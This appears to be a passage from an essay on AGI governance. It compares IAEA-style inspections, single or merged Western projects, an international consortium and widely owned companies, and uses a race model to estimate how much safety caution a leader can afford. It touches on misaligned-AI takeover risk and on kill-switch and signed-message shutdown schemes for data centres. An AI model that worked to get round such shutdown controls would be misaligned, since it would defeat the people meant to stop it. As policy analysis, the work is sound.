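In a consortium, the other members have a reason to distrust the host and a right to ask questions. The usual model for inspection between states is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material from power plants and laboratories to bombs. They count and weigh uranium and plutonium, install cameras and seals, and can ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site. If a state cheats, the agency's board of 35 member states can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency's only punishment is to withdraw its own help.

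The International Atomic Energy Agency's worst failure was in Iraq. During the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found that Iraq was complying. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha, in buildings they hadn't had the right to enter. Under a protocol agreed in 1997, which some 140 states have since brought into force, inspectors can visit more places and take environmental samples. An AI inspector who saw only the training runs a company had declared could miss undeclared ones in the same way.

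Inspectors can succeed without anyone being able to act on their findings, as happened in North Korea. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from a North Korean laboratory and found that the country had probably separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency demanded a special inspection of two more sites. North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

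The agency was also right about Iraq in 2003, when it reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. Its greatest success was in South Africa, which had built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. After the government admitted this in 1993, inspectors examined the records and sites and confirmed that the bombs were gone. But South Africa wanted the world to believe it, and inspections work well for a state with nothing to hide. A lead-holder that had really slowed down would be in the same position.

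However, an AI consortium would need to inspect whichever member was ahead, and the IAEA is a poor model for that. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily and mostly at civilian sites, so the agency has never had the right to inspect an American or Russian bomb factory.

A smaller arrangement between Argentina and Brazil comes closer. Both had nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1991 they set up a joint agency in which inspectors from each country check the other's plants. It still operates alongside the IAEA. Each country's own experts can judge what they see, and a country that turned inspectors away would expect the same treatment. But both countries had already become democracies and begun to trust each other, so the inspections helped to secure a peace that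 politicians had made.

Mutual inspection would be harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Model weights are digital files that anyone with access can copy. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre and measure its electricity use, which would make a big training run hard to hide. But they couldn't tell from the electricity use whether the chips were running safety tests or training a more capable model. To find out, they would need people inside with access to the code and the records of each run.

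In MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", this would mean Japanese or German staff working in American data centres and Americans working in theirs. The members could also make permission to continue a run depend on inspection. Every run would need regular renewal, and a host that turned an inspector away would lose its permission automatically. An inspector's complaint would then stop the run without a vote.

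## Weigh the three holders under different leads

Inspectors can confirm that a lead-holder has slowed down, but how long it can do so without being overtaken depends on the size of its lead, which depends partly on whether it is a company, a government or a consortium. A government that merges its companies removes their closest rivals, but it may also frighten a more distant rival into speeding up. Researchers who have compared the three kinds of holder disagree mainly about which effect is bigger. The 2013 race model can show how much that disagreement matters.

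### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider what would change if the American government merged the leading AI companies or closed all but one. The companies would stop racing each other, but Davidson and Hadshar think this gain is smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow separate companies down and teams inside a single project might still compete. A single project would also end the safety benefits of competition between companies. Rival companies have the expertise to spot one another's failures and a motive to expose them, and they publish safety research partly to look more responsible than the others.

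Merging the American projects could lengthen or shorten the lead over China. Pooling computing power should speed up the American side, and a longer lead would leave more time to stop later. But China might pool its own resources in response, try harder to steal the model, or blockade Taiwan to slow the United States down. A merged project would also be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. Even if the lead grew, stopping at the crucial moment might become politically harder, because the government would have justified the merger as a way to beat China.

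Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They don't expect it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover much. But they stress that they are very unsure, and they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field put it.

Several readers disagreed with them. One compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned AIs. If a misaligned system can do more damage than an aligned one can prevent, the world should draw as few balls as possible. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance that at least one does is 5% with one project, 10% with two and 26% with six, even if none of them cuts corners to win.

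Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at solving alignment. Davidson added that one careful company could help all the others by sharing a method that works, or by publishing convincing evidence that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power. He thinks this effect is stronger for now and for the next few years, but that the balance could easily reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. If he is right, the case for merging projects is strongest when AI is close to that point. He later wrote that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

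Other readers pointed out that a single project is easier to stop because fewer people have to agree. Its researchers could also investigate a warning sign before going further, without worrying about a competitor. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the most important effect of centralising would be to greatly slow progress. In the discussion, he or another reader blamed fusion power's slow progress on a faction that won most of the government funding for one very large type of reactor. Others blamed the materials and electronics of the time. Slower progress would give everyone longer to work on alignment, but if only the American project slowed, it would also lose some of its lead.

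Some readers also worried about theft. Suppose a spy has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single well-guarded project. With three projects and a 33% chance at each, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 70%. Davidson and Hadshar expect that the government could give high-grade security to between two and five projects, which would narrow the gap.

### An international project against its alternatives

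In his proposal for Forethought, MacAskill compares his "Intelsat for AGI" with three alternatives. The table gives the points that bear on safety and leaves out legitimacy and the concentration of power.

| Alternative | Why an international project might be safer | Why it might be less safe |
|---|---|---|
| American government project | Perhaps a longer lead, with more time to pause and less pressure to build dangerous weapons | More bureaucracy, which could let rivals catch up or lead to incompetent handling; harder to keep secrets |
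| Regulated private companies | Less racing and probably better security | Less innovation |
| Project led by the United Nations | Easier to set up, and less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council | China is less likely to join, so a race or a conflict is more likely |

He tentatively prefers the international project. His main doubts are that nobody has governed a technology this way, that a committee may make worse decisions, and that well-regulated companies might concentrate power less.

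Allies could help an American project gain a longer lead than it could alone. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips, and as members they could refuse to supply outsiders. Leaving them out could also create new rivals. MacAskill imagines excluded democracies building an "Airbus for AGI" and threatening to cut corners or even to attack American data centres. Such threats seem far-fetched today, but he thinks governments would behave differently if they expected another country's AGI to leave them powerless.

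### Companies that anyone can own

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) defends a model much closer to the present arrangement. One or several companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world could buy their shares, and the host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Anthropic's stock-market listing was a small step in this direction, although its public shareholders hold only a minority of the votes.

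The safety argument is that a rival government with a stake in the leading company loses less if that company wins, so it has less reason to race or to sabotage the leader. In the race model, its enmity falls. The company and the host government could also each refuse to go ahead with a dangerous system, whereas in a purely national project only the government could.

Bostrom admits that shares are certainly not enough now to make America's rivals abandon their own projects. The American government would probably restrict sales of the most capable AI, so foreign shareholders might get the profits without the technology, and China would still want its own.

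His plan also depends on investors believing that the government will not interfere with the companies. Critics doubt that any such American promise is credible, and the Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude supports their view. Defenders can answer that foreigners still buy American shares and bonds, so they must have some faith in American property law. Wide ownership could also backfire if alignment requires a pause of many years, because millions of investors and several governments would have a financial interest in ending it.

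Bostrom doesn't say whether one company or several would be better. If AGI is an ordinary technology, competition gives customers better products sooner. If the main danger is a misaligned superintelligence, close competitors make it harder for the leader to stop development, so Bostrom's plan would need a way to hold them back.

### Putting numbers on the lead

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a merger would tend to lower the risk by removing teams, but might raise it by increasing enmity. In their public setting, the most safety a leader can maintain without being overtaken equals its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity, with the lead measured as a fraction of the time full precautions would take.

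The example uses Amodei's November estimates, which put the leading company three months ahead of another American company and six to twelve months ahead of China. It takes the midpoint of that range, nine months. The other inputs are assumptions. Full precautions take 12 months, the second American company has an enmity of 0.5, and China has an enmity of 1, so Beijing would consider an American victory as bad as a disaster. The merged project has the same lead over China as the leading company.

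| Holder | Lead over the nearest rival | Rival's enmity | Highest safety level | Caution it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with an American rival | 3 months | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| Merged national project | 9 months | 1 | 0.75 | 9 months |
| Merged project that provokes China | 4 months | 1 | 0.33 | 4 months |

The national project could rank best or worst of the three, depending on how China responds. It has as much room for caution as the company if its lead after the merger is six months, the lower end of Amodei's range. If the merger shortened a nine-month US lead by more than a third, the project would therefore have less room for caution than the company had.

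The guess about enmity matters as much. If the second American company minded losing as much as it minded a disaster, the leading company could keep a safety level of only 0.25, lower than even the national project that provoked China. If the second company's enmity were 0.25, the leader could take full precautions if it were racing only that company. But China, nine months behind with an enmity of 1, would still limit the leader to 0.75, the same level as the merged project.

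The assumption that full precautions take 12 months hardly affects the order. If they took 24 months, every safety level in the table would halve. If they took six, the company and the unprovoked national project would both have time for full precautions, while the project that provoked China would reach 0.67.

Little evidence supports any particular figure for China's response. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an estimate in Anthropic's paper that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. Yet Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier, partly by using smuggled chips and data centres abroad. Adding American computing power might therefore lengthen the American lead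 in AI less than supporters of a merger hope, while closing those routes might lengthen it without a merger.

The rule also assumes that the leader wants as much safety as it can get. The Manhattan Project had no serious rival by the end of 1944 and still didn't slow down. If a national project used less than six of its nine available months for safety, it would be less cautious than a company that used all of its six. But companies may not use all of their available time either. Anthropic's six-week delay would be about a quarter of those six months.

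### A consortium with every rival inside, or all but one

If every serious rival joined one consortium, nobody would be close behind it, and in the model it could take full precautions at any level of enmity. Whether it did would depend on its voting rule, especially on whether one worried member could stop a training run.

One respondent to Davidson and Hadshar points out that the argument for combining the American and Chinese projects is better than the argument for merging American companies. Washington can regulate a race between its own companies, but nobody can regulate one between the United States and China. Davidson and Hadshar think the two countries are very unlikely to agree to work together.

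Another reader doubted that members would put more effort into the shared project than into their own secret projects, to which their spies could pass everything the consortium learned. Suppose that a member's secret project is two months behind and has an enmity of 1. If the other members knew about it, they could reach a safety level of only 0.17 without losing. If they didn't know, they might plan a full year of precautions and lose after two months. A consortium that includes everyone therefore needs inspectors who can find undeclared projects.

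If China stayed outside the consortium, the members would be racing it again. A consortium of American allies with a nine-month lead would reach a safety level of 0.75, the same as the national project. If the members spent three months arguing about budgets and sites, the lead would fall to six months and the safety level to 0.5, no better than the company's. If the allies' control of chip supplies instead added three months to the lead, the consortium could take full precautions.

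Bostrom similarly objects that an international project, such as a "CERN for AGI", would not by itself stop any company or country from continuing its own work, and he doubts that any version possible today would be big enough to have a commanding lead. It would also need a binding agreement to close the competing projects, and governments ready to sign one might also be ready to leave the work to a single regulated company. He accepts that China might be more willing to close its projects for a joint one than for an American corporation.

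### Mixed forms

Some arrangements combine a company's managers with a government's powers. They might get the longer lead of a merged project without all of its drawbacks.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a law could require separate projects to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable AI. If such a law worked perfectly, no American company could overtake the leader by cutting corners, and China would become the nearest rival. The leading company's safety level would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 without a merger. China might find a safety law less alarming than a national project, although it has already called Amodei's proposal for a slower pace an attempt to preserve American dominance. The law would depend on enforcement, because a company that expected others to cheat would face the original race again.

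**A licensed company.** The government could license only one company to develop frontier AI, as Bostrom suggests for a world in which competition is too dangerous. The company would keep its shareholders, and its nearest rival would be China. If foreign shareholdings lowered China's enmity from 1 to 0.75, a nine-month lead would be enough for full precautions. Without a licence or a law covering all the companies, the same shareholdings would not help a company with an American rival three months behind, because that rival would still limit the precautions it could take. The licensed company would lose its expert critics at other companies, so its regulator would need staff who could replace them.

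**A public–private partnership.** The company does the work and officials take part in its decisions, perhaps by meeting it regularly, working inside it or sitting on an oversight board. Bostrom thinks some such arrangement may be necessary if AI improves too quickly for ordinary rule-making. Suppose the company and the government would each refuse a dangerous run half the time, judging independently, and the run needed approval from both. It would go ahead a quarter of the time. If the company depended on government contracts and dropped its objections whenever officials pressed it, as Thiokol's managers did before the Challenger launch, the run would go ahead half the time.

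**A project that only does pre-training.** Davidson and Hadshar also suggest having one project pre-train the models and test their safety, with several companies adapting and selling them. Western developers would then have no race to build the biggest base model. But much of the recent progress has come from training done after pre-training, and companies could keep racing at that stage unless the rules covered it too.

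### A takeover near the brink

The lead can also pass from one type of holder to another just when the holder's decisions matter most. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes how a government might take over from companies. A few officials visit each leading company and ask it, unofficially, to keep them informed. As AGI looks closer, they ask for more, until the government takes partial or complete control. The essay argues that laws on military technology already give officials enough power to threaten a company that refuses, and that AI would have to advance very quickly for a company to escape government control.

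Governments may find AI companies easier to take over than arms manufacturers. According to Bostrom, arms manufacturers protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across politically important districts. An AI company has few employees for its value, and voters may blame it for taking their jobs. Enormous profits would make the company a more tempting target.

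The prospect of a government takeover could affect a company long before one happened. Managers who expect to lose control at the brink have less reason to save their lead for it, because someone else would decide how to use the lead. They might rush to finish before the takeover, or hide their progress from the officials monitoring them. They might also become more careful if they thought an accident would give the government an excuse to step in.

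Safeguards that depend on company policy might not survive the change. A new owner could quickly end Anthropic's 14-day wait, which is an experiment, and METR's evaluators could lose their access as soon as the project became secret. Staff who joined a company to make AI safe might refuse to work for the military. The government might also take control of several companies without merging them, and they could then keep racing each other under officials who worry about China.

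An early takeover gives China years to respond, which makes the four-month lead in the example more likely. A late takeover gives China less time, but it leaves the new managers little time to learn how the model works, appoint someone with the power to stop a run, or decide what evidence would make them use that power. They would make those decisions under the greatest pressure the project had faced.

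Consortia have the same problem if the host country seizes the project. MacAskill proposes splitting the weights among the members and giving their leaders kill switches. Bostrom suggests a similar way to protect a company from its own government, in which data centres would run only while enough countries kept sending them signed messages. A large enough group could shut them down by stopping, but no country could do so alone. This would make a seizure less rewarding, though a host that feared a shutdown might first copy the weights somewhere safe.

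An assessor should therefore judge both the current holder and the one likely to be in charge at the brink. For a company, the assessor should find out which safeguards are legally binding and which the next owner could drop. Officials who expect to take over a company could agree beforehand which of its safety staff would keep the power to stop a training run.
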